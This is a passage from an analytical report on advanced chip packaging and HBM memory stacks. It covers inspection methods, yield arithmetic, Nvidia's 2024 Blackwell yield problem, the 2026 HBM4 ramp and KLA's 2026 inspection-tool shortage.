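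Attaching each module to its substrate is mechanically the hardest step. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree Celsius, while a typical organic substrate expands by about 15. As the package cools from roughly 220 °C, where the solder sets, to 20 °C, an unattached substrate would shrink about 72 micrometres more than the silicon over the 29 millimetres from the centre to the edge of a large module. The C4 bumps hold the two together, so the package bends and the outermost bumps take much of the strain. The bending may leave some bumps unjoined, and the package may later not be flat enough to solder onto a circuit board.

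Each finished package then goes through electrical test, followed by a system-level test that runs it under conditions closer to normal use. Teradyne (2026), which sells test equipment, presents physical measurement, electrical test and system-level test as successive layers of protection. It uses "known-good everything" to describe the aim of checking every component before it is joined to a more expensive one.

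### The limits of looking inside

| Method | What it finds in a package | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Optical | Wrong bump heights, missing or bridged bumps, misplaced parts | Can't show joints hidden under a die |
| Infrared | Cracks and voids in silicon and insulating layers | Metal blocks the light |
| X-ray | Misaligned or unjoined bumps, voids in solder | Slow at fine resolution; a high dose can damage HBM |
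| Acoustic | Voids in underfill, delamination, cracks | Misses defects smaller than about 10 micrometres; usually needs water |
| Electrical | Broken, shorted and faulty circuits | Can pass a weak joint; comes after most of the money has been spent |

X-ray imaging is the only method in the table that can show the shape of a solder joint in the middle of a finished package. Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, scanned an older Nvidia accelerator, the P100, which TSMC also packaged with CoWoS. At a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, they still could not make out the interposer's wiring beneath the microbumps. They recommend that a feature be two to three times as large as the resolution, because a defect usually occupies only part of it.

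The team also simulated X-ray inspection on a production line, with one defective microbump among normal ones. The system had a resolution of about 7 micrometres, so by their rule the smallest features it could show clearly were 14 to 21 micrometres. Their microbumps were 12 to 27 micrometres high. A missing bump would probably be visible, but a small void inside a bump would not. The team deliberately placed the X-ray source far from the package to highlight the problem, and a tool designed for microbumps should do better.

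X-ray inspection takes longer at finer resolution. In Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging*, Brad Perkins of Nordson says that a full three-dimensional image can require thousands of exposures and that a factory can't spend an hour on every chip. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia and TSMC planned to make more than a million Blackwell chips a quarter, or about 460 an hour. If each full scan took an hour, scanning every chip would require about 460 X-ray machines running nonstop. If a few images taken at an angle were enough, and took one minute per chip, eight machines could inspect every chip.

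X-ray tools therefore often inspect only a sample. Engineers who diagnose failed packages most want better imaging of buried structures, according to the industry survey in *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026). They rated its importance at 8.18 out of 10, compared with 7.27 for defect detection by machine learning.

### How losses compound

When every part of a package has to work, the yield of the package is the product of the yields of its parts. Intel's Pooya Tadayon gives this rule for stacked chips:

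Y = Y1 × Y2 × Y3 × … × Yn

A B200 package works only if all ten of its compute dies and HBM stacks are good and TSMC has attached each one properly. If each part independently has a 99% chance of meeting both conditions, the package yield is 0.99^10, or about 90%. At 99.5%, the yield is about 95%, so halving each part's failure rate roughly halves the number of failed packages.

| Chance that each part is good and well attached | Package yield, 10 parts | Package yield, 20 parts |
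|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

The 20-part column is relevant because the bridges can fail too. Hu and colleagues built a CoWoS-L test package with more than ten bridges beneath three logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

If a package has a million joints and all of them must work, losing no more than 1% of packages to bad joints requires a joint failure rate of about one in 100 million. The real requirement is looser because many joints carry power in parallel and designers can include spare signal connections.

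A failed package also wastes its good parts. Suppose TSMC assembles 10,000 packages at 99% per part. The 100,000 compute dies and memory stacks that go into them include about 1,000 that are bad or badly attached. About 956 packages fail, and they contain some 9,560 parts. The 1,000 faults have therefore destroyed about 8,560 good parts. Most of the loss would disappear if TSMC could find the bad dies and stacks before assembly, which is why makers of these packages pay for thorough testing of each die. ("High-bandwidth memory stacks" describes how the memory makers build and test theirs.)

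The order of assembly also reduces the losses from defective interposers. Hu and colleagues call CoWoS-L a "chip last" process because TSMC completes the upper side of the interposer before it attaches any expensive dies. If 2% of 10,000 interposers are bad and TSMC finds them at that point, it loses 200 interposers. If it finds them at final test, it also loses the 400 compute dies and 1,600 memory stacks attached to them.

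### From samples to every unit

Inspecting a sample works well for faults that affect many units, such as damage from a worn saw blade, but it catches few random faults. If an air bubble forms under one die in one package, a factory will find it only by inspecting that package. When a die on an ordinary wafer later fails its electrical test, the factory discards only that die, but when a B200 fails, it discards ten parts, most of them good.

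If the parts of a package are worth $5,000 and 1% of interposers have a fault that inspection could find, inspecting every interposer before attaching the dies would save up to $50 per package. Inspecting one in ten would save up to $5 per package, plus whatever the factory gains from noticing an excursion sooner. Checking every unit becomes more worthwhile as the parts become more expensive, even if the fault rate stays the same.

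Packaging features are also large enough to make this practical. Nathan Peng of Onto Innovation says optical inspection can cover up to 100 wafers an hour with pixels of about 10 micrometres. Pixels of 1 micrometre would cut that to about one wafer an hour at the same data rate. Even then, inspecting the packaging takes far less work than searching for 15-nanometre defects on a compute wafer.

Toolmakers report that customers are moving in this direction. At an event covered by the technology blogger Jillian Carapella, a speaker from Onto described growing demand to inspect and measure every die at every step. The industry association SEMI, summarising a packaging conference, also described imaging moving into the assembly line to find hidden faults that electrical tests can't fully characterise. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. Frank Chen of the X-ray toolmaker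 Bruker conceded to Semiconductor Engineering that managers still need to see a commercial case for full inspection.

More inspections can also reduce output. If a package passes through five inspections and each wrongly rejects 1% of good units, the factory throws away about 5% of its good packages. Warping makes false rejections more common because parts of a bent wafer fall out of focus. Die positions also vary slightly, so comparing one package with the next reveals many harmless differences. Machine-learning filters can screen these out, but a new package design provides few real defects to train them on.

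### The Blackwell yield problem of 2024

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and initially expected to ship it in the second quarter. On 2 August the news site The Information, citing two unnamed sources, reported that a design flaw would delay it by three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues*.

Two days later, Patel and colleagues wrote in a more technical account that embedding several fine-pitch bridges in an organic interposer could cause the dies, bridges, interposer and substrate to expand by different amounts, which would warp the package. They also reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, which need very accurate placement between the two compute dies, and that it had to redesign the top few metal layers and the bumps of the compute die.

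Nvidia made its first detailed statement on 28 August in its *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing for investors. It said it had changed the Blackwell GPU mask "to improve production yield". It planned to start ramping up production in its fourth financial quarter, roughly November 2024 to January 2025, and to ship several billion dollars' worth of Blackwell GPUs then. Quartz reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts on a call the same day that no functional changes had been necessary.

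Nvidia's gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in one quarter. In the filing, Nvidia attributed the drop mainly to provisions for "low-yielding Blackwell material" and a larger share of new products. At the earlier margin, gross profit would have been about $1 billion higher, but Nvidia didn't say how much of the difference came from the provisions.

In October, Huang said more bluntly that a design flaw in Blackwell had left the chip functional but made the yield low, and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault", according to TechCentral's *Nvidia Blackwell design flaw fixed with TSMC help* (2024). The Fly's *Nvidia says flaw in Blackwell AI chips fixed with TSMC’s help* reports that he credited TSMC with helping Nvidia recover and said a Blackwell computer required seven new types of chip to enter production at the same time. Capacity's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen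 Huang* adds that the flaw involved the processor die and that TSMC discovered it late, but before mass production.

These accounts are fairly consistent with each other. A new GPU mask fits the rumoured changes to the chip's top metal layers, and moving wires or bumps could make a die less sensitive to a package that bends. But Nvidia confirmed only a design flaw, a low yield and a mask change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* notes that nobody had officially confirmed the thermal explanation.

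TSMC had tested CoWoS-L for this kind of stress. Hu and colleagues put test packages through 1,500 cycles between −40 and 125 °C and found no significant change in electrical resistance. They expected the moulded interposer to cushion the stress between the silicon and the substrate. But such tests measure whether finished packages survive, not what share of them work in the first place. The test packages also didn't contain Nvidia's dies, and a process that works for one design can fail on another, as with systematic defects on a wafer.

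The delay to the first shipments was shorter than early reports suggested. Tim Culpan's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* (Culpium) reports that suppliers had planned to deliver the first large Blackwell servers in late October and early November 2024. The date slipped to January, then moved up to the first week of December. Fortune (2024) pointed out that a fourth-quarter start still met Nvidia's broader promise to ship in the second half of the year.

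Blackwell volumes were probably affected more than dates. Patel and colleagues expected lower output through the first half of 2025, with Nvidia selling more of its older Hopper accelerators to fill part of the gap. They also expected Nvidia to reserve most of its Blackwell supply for large rack systems and to drop the B200 from standard eight-GPU servers after small initial volumes. That forecast was at least partly wrong, since TechInsights took its B200 from a standard server.

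The episode is good evidence that yield can limit the supply of accelerators. The chip worked as designed, but it reached customers late and in smaller numbers because too few packages were usable. The episode is not evidence of a shortage of inspection tools. None of these accounts mentions one, and more X-ray or acoustic machines would not have removed a flaw in the design. Finding the flaw earlier might have saved some weeks, but if the cause was warping, it would have become fully visible only after TSMC had assembled real dies, bridges and substrates and heated them for soldering.

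A shortage of packaging capacity also affected Blackwell at the same time. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC didn't have enough CoWoS-L capacity because it had spent the previous two years building CoWoS-S lines. To add CoWoS-L capacity, TSMC was building a new factory and converting some of the CoWoS-S lines.

### Larger packages and the capacity to make them

Nvidia's current generation is Vera Rubin, a platform that SemiAnalysis describes as six silicon products. When Nvidia announced the Rubin accelerator in 2025, it showed two compute dies, each nearly as large as the exposure field, and eight stacks of the newer HBM4 memory. The ten-part calculation therefore still applies to the Rubin accelerator as a minimum.

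TSMC is preparing for packages with many more parts. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* describes a sample that Hou, Lee and colleagues built in 2023, with six logic dies, 12 HBM stacks and 18 bridges on an interposer of about 4,000 square millimetres. If each of the 18 dies and stacks had a 99% yield, the package yield would be 83%, compared with 90% for a package with ten such parts. To reach 90% with 18 parts, each would need a yield of about 99.4%.

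Hou and colleagues expect attachment to the substrate to become the bottleneck once the interposer's longer side reaches 75 to 85 millimetres. Their solution extends the interposer's wiring across the whole 91-by-91-millimetre package. The bumps underneath can then be 400 to 500 micrometres apart instead of 100 to 130, and the extra layers absorb some of the stress. A smaller version, with four HBM stacks, warped by 65 micrometres at room temperature and about 150 at 240 °C. Acoustic images showed nothing abnormal after the reliability tests. This shows that TSMC can build such a package, but each test used only one or two packages, far too few to estimate the yield.

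Large interposers also waste wafer area because large rectangles fit poorly in a circle. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 16 interposers of 2,900 square millimetres but only about eight of 5,000. Panel-level packaging replaces the wafer with a rectangular sheet. A square panel 300 millimetres on each side has only 27% more area than the wafer, yet it would hold about 15 of the larger interposers. But a mistake in one process step could ruin almost twice as many packages, and a large sheet of mixed materials is difficult to keep flat. *Advanced packaging shifts toward system integration as AI renews semiconductor talent appeal* (Chen, 2026) lists panel-level packaging among the emerging challenges that KLA and others discussed at a conference in Singapore in September 2026.

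Hybrid bonding will bring a different inspection problem. It joins copper pads directly, without solder, which allows much closer connections. A tiny particle can hold the two surfaces apart and leave a void, and slight dips in the copper can prevent contact. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) concludes that no single inspection method can reliably detect every cause of yield loss.

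TSMC's CoWoS page confirms that the company is still expanding its packaging capacity but gives no number of wafers per month. The 2024 target for Blackwell allows a rough calculation of what one product needs. At 16 packages per wafer and a 90% yield, a million working packages a quarter would take about 23,000 wafers a month. Raising the yield to 95% would save about 1,200 of them. At eight packages per wafer and a 90% yield, the same output would take about 46,000. Package size can therefore use up new capacity much faster than better yield can free it. ("Where inspection enters forecasts of AI compute" considers packaging as a limit on total output.)

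Some accelerator designers may turn to other suppliers, such as Intel, whose EMIB-T packaging also uses silicon bridges. In its coverage of a 2026 packaging conference, SemiAnalysis calls EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages and expects Google to use it in a future AI chip.

### The market for packaging inspection

On its June-quarter earnings call, KLA (2026) forecast that its sales of process-control systems for advanced packaging would reach about $1.1 billion in 2026, more than 70% above 2025. It had previously expected growth in the high 50s percent. The new forecast implies 2025 sales of a little under $650 million.

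Futurum Research's *KLA Corporation Q2 FY 2026 Results Beat on AI-Led Demand* (2026) reports a different figure for 2025, about $950 million of advanced packaging systems revenue. This figure uses a wider definition, which probably includes KLA's tools for processing packages as well as inspecting them. Because the $1.1 billion measures something different, comparing the two to get growth of only 16% would be misleading.

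KLA also expects these sales to grow almost twice as fast as the advanced packaging market. That could mean chipmakers are doing more inspection per package, or that KLA is taking business from competitors. Onto Innovation sells optical and infrared inspection tools, and Camtek specialises in optical inspection and measuring bump heights. Nordson supplies acoustic and X-ray systems, and Bruker supplies X-ray systems. Chipmakers therefore have more suppliers to choose from for packaging inspection than for the most sensitive wafer inspection.

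According to Futurum Research, customers were waiting for factory space in early 2026, and this determined how quickly KLA shipped its packaging tools in the first half of the year. KLA's growth therefore doesn't show that packaging lines were short of inspection tools.

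## High-bandwidth memory stacks

The eight memory stacks in a Blackwell package reach TSMC as finished parts. Each stack consists of 8, 12 or 16 thin DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Thousands of vertical copper wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the dies and connect them. HBM4, the newest generation in volume production, goes into Nvidia's Rubin accelerators.

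### Making a stack

Memory makers form the transistors on a DRAM wafer, then etch holes roughly 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep into the silicon, line them with an insulator and fill them with copper. Next, they add the wiring, test every die and place small solder bumps on the surface.

At this point the copper reaches only partway through the wafer, which is 775 micrometres thick. The factory glues the wafer face down to a temporary carrier and grinds away more than nine tenths of the silicon to expose the buried ends of the copper. It adds pads to those ends, removes the carrier and saws the wafer into dies. A machine then takes the dies that passed their tests and stacks them on a wafer of base dies.

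SK Hynix places all the dies first, melts the solder in every layer at once and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron put a film of resin between the dies and press each die down with heat.

An HBM4 stack can be at most 775 micrometres thick, so adding layers requires thinner dies. A taller stack would stick up above the processor beside it and get in the way of the cooling plate. SK Hynix's Jaesik Lee explained the limit at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*. The article gives a die thickness of around 50 micrometres for a 16-layer stack, with gaps half as wide as in a 12-layer stack. Sixteen dies of exactly 50 micrometres would total 800, so the average must be lower. If the base die takes up 60 micrometres, about 45 remain for each layer and its gap.

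Dies this thin bend easily. Lee said the main manufacturing challenge of 16-layer stacks was keeping the dies flat while filling the narrower gaps. Customers were still qualifying these stacks in August.

| Step | Typical faults | Usual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and filling TSVs | Shallow holes, voids in the copper, leaks through the insulating liner | Optical depth measurement, cross-sections of samples, electrical test |
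| Thinning | Cracks, uneven thickness, TSVs that don't reach the surface | Infrared thickness measurement, optical inspection |
| Bumping and sawing | Missing or uneven bumps, chipped edges, particles | Optical inspection, bump height measurement, infrared for cracks |
| Stacking and bonding | Misaligned dies, unjoined or bridged bumps | Alignment measurement, X-rays of samples |
| Filling and moulding | Voids, separated layers, warping | Acoustic microscopy, flatness measurement |
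| Final test | Faulty memory cells, broken or slow connections | Electrical test at different speeds and temperatures |

The middle and lower layers of a finished stack are the hardest to inspect. The bumps in successive layers line up vertically, so they overlap in an ordinary X-ray image, and separating them takes images from many angles. Ultrasound weakens at every boundary, and a void near the top hides whatever is below it. A partly hollow TSV can pass an electrical test because it still conducts. SK Hynix vice president Unoh Kwon raised the problem at an SPIE conference in February 2026. According to *AI Is Both the Problem and the Solution Driving Semiconductor Manufacturing Forward* (2026), each layer in a stack of up to 20 dies adds warpage, and stacking can hide defects from conventional inspection.

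### The yield of 8, 12 and 16 layers

Suppose each layer independently has a 99% chance of containing a good, properly bonded die. A 12-layer stack then has a yield of 0.99^12, or about 89%, before counting the base die.

| Layers | Stack yield at 99% per layer | Stack yield at 99.5% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| 12 | 88.6% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 92.3% |

A 16-layer stack with a 99.5% yield per layer has about the same overall yield as an eight-layer stack with a 99% yield per layer. A manufacturer that doubles the number of layers therefore has to halve the failure rate of each layer to keep the overall yield about the same.

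Neither rate would be possible without testing the dies first. Suppose 80% of the DRAM dies on a wafer work, the usual threshold for mature production according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026). A stack of 12 untested dies would have a 7% chance of working. If the wafer test catches 95% of the bad dies, about 1.2% of the dies that pass are still bad, and the stack yield is 86% before any bonding losses. If the test catches 99% of them, the yield is 97%. Thinning, sawing and bonding can also damage dies that have passed.

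Repair circuits help as well. DRAM dies have spare rows and columns of memory cells, which the manufacturer can substitute for faulty ones. HBM stacks also have spare vertical connections. If a layer has 4,000 signal connections and each has a 1 in 400,000 chance of failing, about 1% of layers would fail without spares. If every 40 connections share one spare, a layer fails only when at least two of the 41 connections in a group are bad, which happens in about one layer in two million.

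This calculation assumes that connections fail independently, but a void or a warped corner can disconnect many neighbouring bumps at once and use up all the nearby spares. Repair therefore works best on small, isolated faults, while X-ray and acoustic inspection are better at finding large faults than small ones.

Stack height also affects how many accelerators a given supply of DRAM can equip. At a yield of 99% per layer, 12,000 dies make either 1,000 stacks of 12 layers, of which 886 work, or 1,500 stacks of eight layers, of which 1,384 work. The shorter stacks give only 4% more working memory but 56% more working stacks. An accelerator with eight of the shorter stacks would have a third less memory than one with eight of the taller stacks.

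Nvidia seems to be moving toward shorter stacks. It has reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of eight-layer HBM4 to balance heat, packaging yields and tight supply (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). The two suppliers aim to start volume shipments in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*). On its October 2026 earnings call, SK Hynix said shorter stacks let customers get more stacks from the same total capacity (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

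### Solder bumps and hybrid bonding

Solder tolerates small errors because melted bumps can absorb slight differences in height and pull a misplaced die towards its correct position. A particle 100 nanometres across can sit in the gap between two dies without doing harm.

Hybrid bonding joins dies directly, leaving no gap between them. The factory polishes the copper pads and the surrounding insulator until they are almost perfectly flat, then presses two surfaces together so that the insulators stick. Heating the stack expands the copper until the pads meet and join. Because this method uses no solder, the stack has room for more layers or thicker dies.

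The copper has to start slightly below the insulator, a dip that engineers call dishing. A pad 1 micrometre thick expands by about 5 nanometres when heated by 280 °C, so if the dip is too deep, the pads never touch. If the copper sticks out, it holds the insulators apart. The factory therefore has to control pad height to within a few nanometres.

Particles are also a greater problem. By a standard elastic estimate, a 100-nanometre particle would keep a 40-micrometre-thick die from touching its neighbour across a circle about a quarter of a millimetre wide, assuming an initial bond energy of 0.2 joules per square metre. That circle would contain about 500 pads if they were 10 micrometres apart.

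Packaging lines that use hybrid bonding will therefore need some of the sensitive inspection tools that wafer factories use. KLA made this point to investors in June 2026, according to Quartr. Most of the inspection must happen before bonding, because acoustic microscopy could find the quarter-millimetre void afterwards but would miss a single unjoined pad a few micrometres wide.

HBM4 still uses solder bumps. Samsung publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4 in May 2025, but the standards body JEDEC made it less urgent by raising the maximum stack thickness from 720 to 775 micrometres, which let manufacturers keep using bumps. SK Hynix doesn't expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, the next version, so it would adopt the technique in HBM5 at the earliest. Industry sources cited by Tom's Hardware claim that SK Hynix ordered its first hybrid bonding system for mass production in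 March 2026, for about $15 million.

Hybrid bonding may not be ready even for HBM5. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, points to process control and cost as the obstacles. Samsung may postpone volume production of hybrid-bonded HBM until 2029 or 2030, according to Korean industry reports cited in TechNews' *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026). Manufacturers are also discussing a height limit of 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-layer stacks, which would let them use solder for even longer.

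### The HBM4 ramp of 2026

HBM4 was late partly because Nvidia wanted each data connection to run at about 11 gigabits per second, well above the industry standard. Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher* reports that all three memory makers had to redesign their products, which delayed mass production by at least a quarter. Nvidia's decision to keep selling Blackwell for longer also made HBM4 less urgent. In January 2026, TrendForce reported that all three makers had resubmitted samples, and it expected mass production no earlier than the end of March.

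TrendForce expected Samsung to qualify first because Samsung used a newer DRAM process and made the base die in its own advanced logic factory. The Bell reported that SK Hynix started delivering its 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in volume in late June (cited in Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*).

Micron's position was less clear. Wccftech's *The memory industry is at a turning point with HBM4* attributes Micron's heat problems and lower speeds to a base die that the company designed itself and didn't make on an advanced process. Micron reportedly had to redesign the die. In *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin*, NewMaxx (2026) reposted a March headline announcing that volume production had begun, but in April analysts still expected problems with Micron's approval. According to Parameter (2026), Jensen Huang said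 on 5 June that all three suppliers had qualified.

Reports conflict on Samsung's yields for HBM4. In April, the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz put the yield of Samsung's DRAM dies for HBM4 below 60%. In July, *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) reported that the yield of the same DRAM process had passed 80% early in the year, and that some observers put Samsung's HBM4 yield at about 70%. By August, the HBM4 yield was close to 80%, according to *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* (Wang, 2026).

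On 6 November, 조 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다*, put SK Hynix's HBM4 yield in the mid-60% range. Six days later, 杨 (2026), in *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%*, cited a Chosun Biz report that put it above 70%. SK Hynix hasn't published a figure, but it told investors in October that HBM4 yield had exceeded its plan and that it had raised its target.

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of yield. If 80% of DRAM dies work and 88.6% of 12-layer stacks made from good dies work, about 71% of the original dies end up in a working stack. A company could reasonably call any of these three figures its yield. The first and last roughly match the July report of 80% for Samsung's DRAM and 70% for its HBM4, though that may be a coincidence.

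Estimates of market share have been just as unstable. In June, analysts expected SK Hynix to supply 60% to 70% of Vera Rubin's HBM4 and Samsung 25% to 30%, according to Parameter. By October, the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in total third-quarter HBM revenue (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). The two estimates cover different products, but they suggest that Samsung recovered faster than many analysts had expected.

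In April, TrendForce lowered its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 29% to 22%, and raised Blackwell's from 61% to 71%. It attributed the change partly to HBM4 validation, and also to a change of network chips, higher power use and liquid cooling. ZDNet reported that Rubin's delay would in turn lead SK Hynix to cut its planned HBM4 shipments for the year by 20% to 30% and make more HBM3E and server memory instead.

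Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That equals about 19% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. This percentage neither confirms nor refutes TrendForce's 22%, which is a share of units over a whole year. SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

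More inspection tools would not have made HBM4 run at 11 gigabits per second. Once production was under way, though, yield directly affected supply. SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could provide, so it could have sold any extra stacks that a higher yield gave it. ("Where inspection enters forecasts of AI compute" considers HBM as a limit on total output.)

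### Why DRAM makers inspect more

DRAM makers used to need less inspection than logic makers because a DRAM die is mostly a repetitive array with spare rows and columns, and the manufacturer lost only that die if it was bad. In a 12-layer HBM stack, a bad die that goes unnoticed can also waste 11 good ones and a base die. KLA's managers, as summarised by Quartr, also cite larger dies as a reason for more inspection.

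EUV lithography is another reason DRAM needs more inspection. DRAM makers now use it for some of their finest layers, so they need to deal with the same random printing faults and mask checks as logic factories. Chosun Biz reports that Samsung uses EUV for more DRAM layers than its rivals do. KLA told investors in January 2026 that process control intensity in DRAM had risen considerably and was approaching the level in logic, according to Statementdog's *科磊 (KLAC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

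KLA's sales mix is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it. The company expected memory to make up about 40% of its process-control system sales to chipmakers in the March quarter, with DRAM making up about 85% of memory sales. DRAM would then account for about 34% of the total, compared with 60% for logic.

Whether DRAM makers inspect as intensively as logic makers depends on how much they spend on other equipment. If DRAM makers spent half as much on wafer equipment as logic makers, KLA would earn 13% more from each dollar of that spending in DRAM than in logic. If they spent 70% as much, KLA would earn 19% less. KLA describes DRAM as close to logic but still below it, which would fit a figure somewhat above 57%, the level at which it would earn the same from each dollar in both.

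One quarter's sales mix can't show a rise over time either. KLA's DRAM tool sales could grow because factories inspect each wafer more or because they process more wafers. The mix may also understate HBM's effect, since Samsung and TSMC make HBM4 base dies in logic factories, and KLA would probably count tools for those factories as logic sales.

SK Hynix's latest expansion has the same ambiguity. *“AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company was discussing orders for HBM4 bonding, cutting and inspection tools, with the new capacity due to start running in the first half of 2027. A company adding production lines would need more inspection tools even if it inspected each stack no more than before.

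## The 2026 shortage of inspection tools

In the first half of 2026, KLA could not make as many inspection tools as chipmakers wanted to buy. KLA is by far the largest supplier, so its sales and its executives' statements are the best record of the shortage. Supply was tight for about two quarters and then grew quickly. It is harder to tell whether the shortage reduced accelerator production, because many of the factories waiting for tools were still unfinished.

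### From normal lead times to sold out

In October 2025, KLA said its normal lead time (the time between ordering a tool and receiving it) was seven to nine months. On the January 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Bren Higgins said KLA was "virtually sold out across most of our products" for the first half of the year, according to Statementdog's transcript. Lead times were getting longer, and most discussions of new orders were about deliveries in late 2026 and in 2027, a wait of roughly nine months to more than a year.

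Part of that wait came from customers' construction schedules rather than KLA's capacity. A chipmaker whose factory will open in a year has no use for the tools in six months. Higgins said optical components were probably the biggest factor in the first-half shortage, but that the readiness of customers' buildings would also affect when KLA shipped.

In April, KLA's managers said customers were trying to secure equipment deliveries with unprecedented urgency, according to Barchart's *KLAC Q1 Deep Dive* (2026). Barchart's *KLA Corporation's Q1 Earnings Call* adds that most of the demand was for advanced products. KLA sells largely the same advanced tools to memory and logic makers, so factories making HBM were competing for them with factories making compute dies.

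By July, the supply of parts with long lead times was growing, and KLA expected its second-half revenue to be about 20% higher than its first-half revenue. In January, Higgins had expected a rise of around 10%.

| Quarter ending | Midpoint of KLA's forecast | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | – | $3.21 billion |
| December 2025 | $3.225 billion | $3.30 billion |
| March 2026 | $3.35 billion | $3.415 billion |
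| June 2026 | $3.575 billion | $3.66 billion |
| September 2026 | $4.0 billion | $4.14 billion |
| December 2026 | $4.7 billion | – |

The March figure comes from a KLA results release (2026) and the latest figure from KLA's 28 October release (2026). EconoTimes' *KLA's 2027 Outlook Places the Wafer-Equipment Market Above $200 Billion* (2026) gives the December forecast. If KLA meets it, revenue in the second half will be 25% higher than in the first. Compared with a year earlier, revenue rose 13% in the first half and would rise 36% in the second. The totals include some other businesses, but process control, including its service contracts, brought in 91% of revenue in the September quarter.

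A supply limit that loosened around the middle of the year would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show how large the shortage was. Suppose a toolmaker has parts for 100 tools in the first half, and customers want 110. In the second half customers want 115, and the toolmaker has enough parts to deliver those plus the ten late ones. Sales rise 25%, from 100 to 125, although demand has risen by less than 5%. A toolmaker with no shortage would report the same sales if its customers wanted 100 tools in the first half and 125 in the second because their buildings were ready. Two analysts asked Higgins in January how much growth KLA had lost to the shortage, and he gave no figure.

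### Why KLA couldn't build more tools quickly

KLA had to order the parts with the longest lead times two to three quarters ahead, so its decisions in mid-2025 limited how many tools it could ship in the first half of 2026. Demand then grew faster than the industry expected. In January 2026, KLA forecast that chipmakers would spend about $135 billion on wafer equipment that year, including equipment for advanced packaging. It raised the forecast to a little over $150 billion by July and to the mid-$150 billions by October, about 15% above January's figure.

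Optics are slow to make because the most sensitive tools use deep ultraviolet light, which ordinary glass absorbs. Lenses for wavelengths near 190 nanometres need very pure fused silica or crystals such as calcium fluoride. The manufacturer polishes a surface, measures it and polishes it again until its shape is accurate to within a few nanometres. Broadband tools are harder still because each lens material bends short wavelengths more than long ones, so a single lens would focus them at different distances. Designers correct this by using mirrors or by combining many lenses, though few transparent materials are available for the lenses.

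Rick Wallace, KLA's chief executive, said in January that KLA can add optics capacity but not quickly, because increasing output of very complex optics takes a lot of work. He named no suppliers. He and Higgins spoke of optical components in general, so the shortage may also have included parts of the plasma light source, such as the mirrors that collect its light.

Inspection tools also need a lot of computer memory. The tool in the earlier example of a one-hour scan reads about 8 billion pixels a second, or about 8 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. Its computer has to hold the image of part of one die until the matching part of the next die arrives. AI data centres use so much memory that its price rose sharply in late 2025. In January Higgins expected the higher price to cut KLA's 2026 gross margin by 0.75 to 1 percentage point, with the effect easing by the end of the year. In July he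 put the effect at slightly more than one point and expected it to last through 2027.

One percent of the June quarter's revenue is about $37 million. KLA prioritized securing memory, and Higgins said in July that it had succeeded. Expensive memory therefore made the tools more costly to build but apparently didn't limit how many KLA could ship.

A lack of money didn't cause the shortage either. In March 2026 KLA (2026) announced that it would buy back up to $7 billion of its own shares, on top of $3.9 billion remaining under an earlier plan, and raised its dividend by 21%. KLA also seems to have been spending heavily on parts. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from 38% of revenue in the December quarter to 18% in the March quarter, then rose to 22% in the June quarter. Cash flow also varies with tax bills and when customers pay, but in July Higgins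 said KLA had made significant investments in working capital, which includes stocks of parts, and in its facilities.

KLA could have ordered more optics in 2025 as a precaution, but a company in its position has little incentive to, since surplus parts cost money and most customers stay even when they have to wait. Wallace told investors in January that the delays would not reduce KLA's market share. By July, Higgins was saying that a company with such long lead times had to prepare for the more optimistic demand forecasts.

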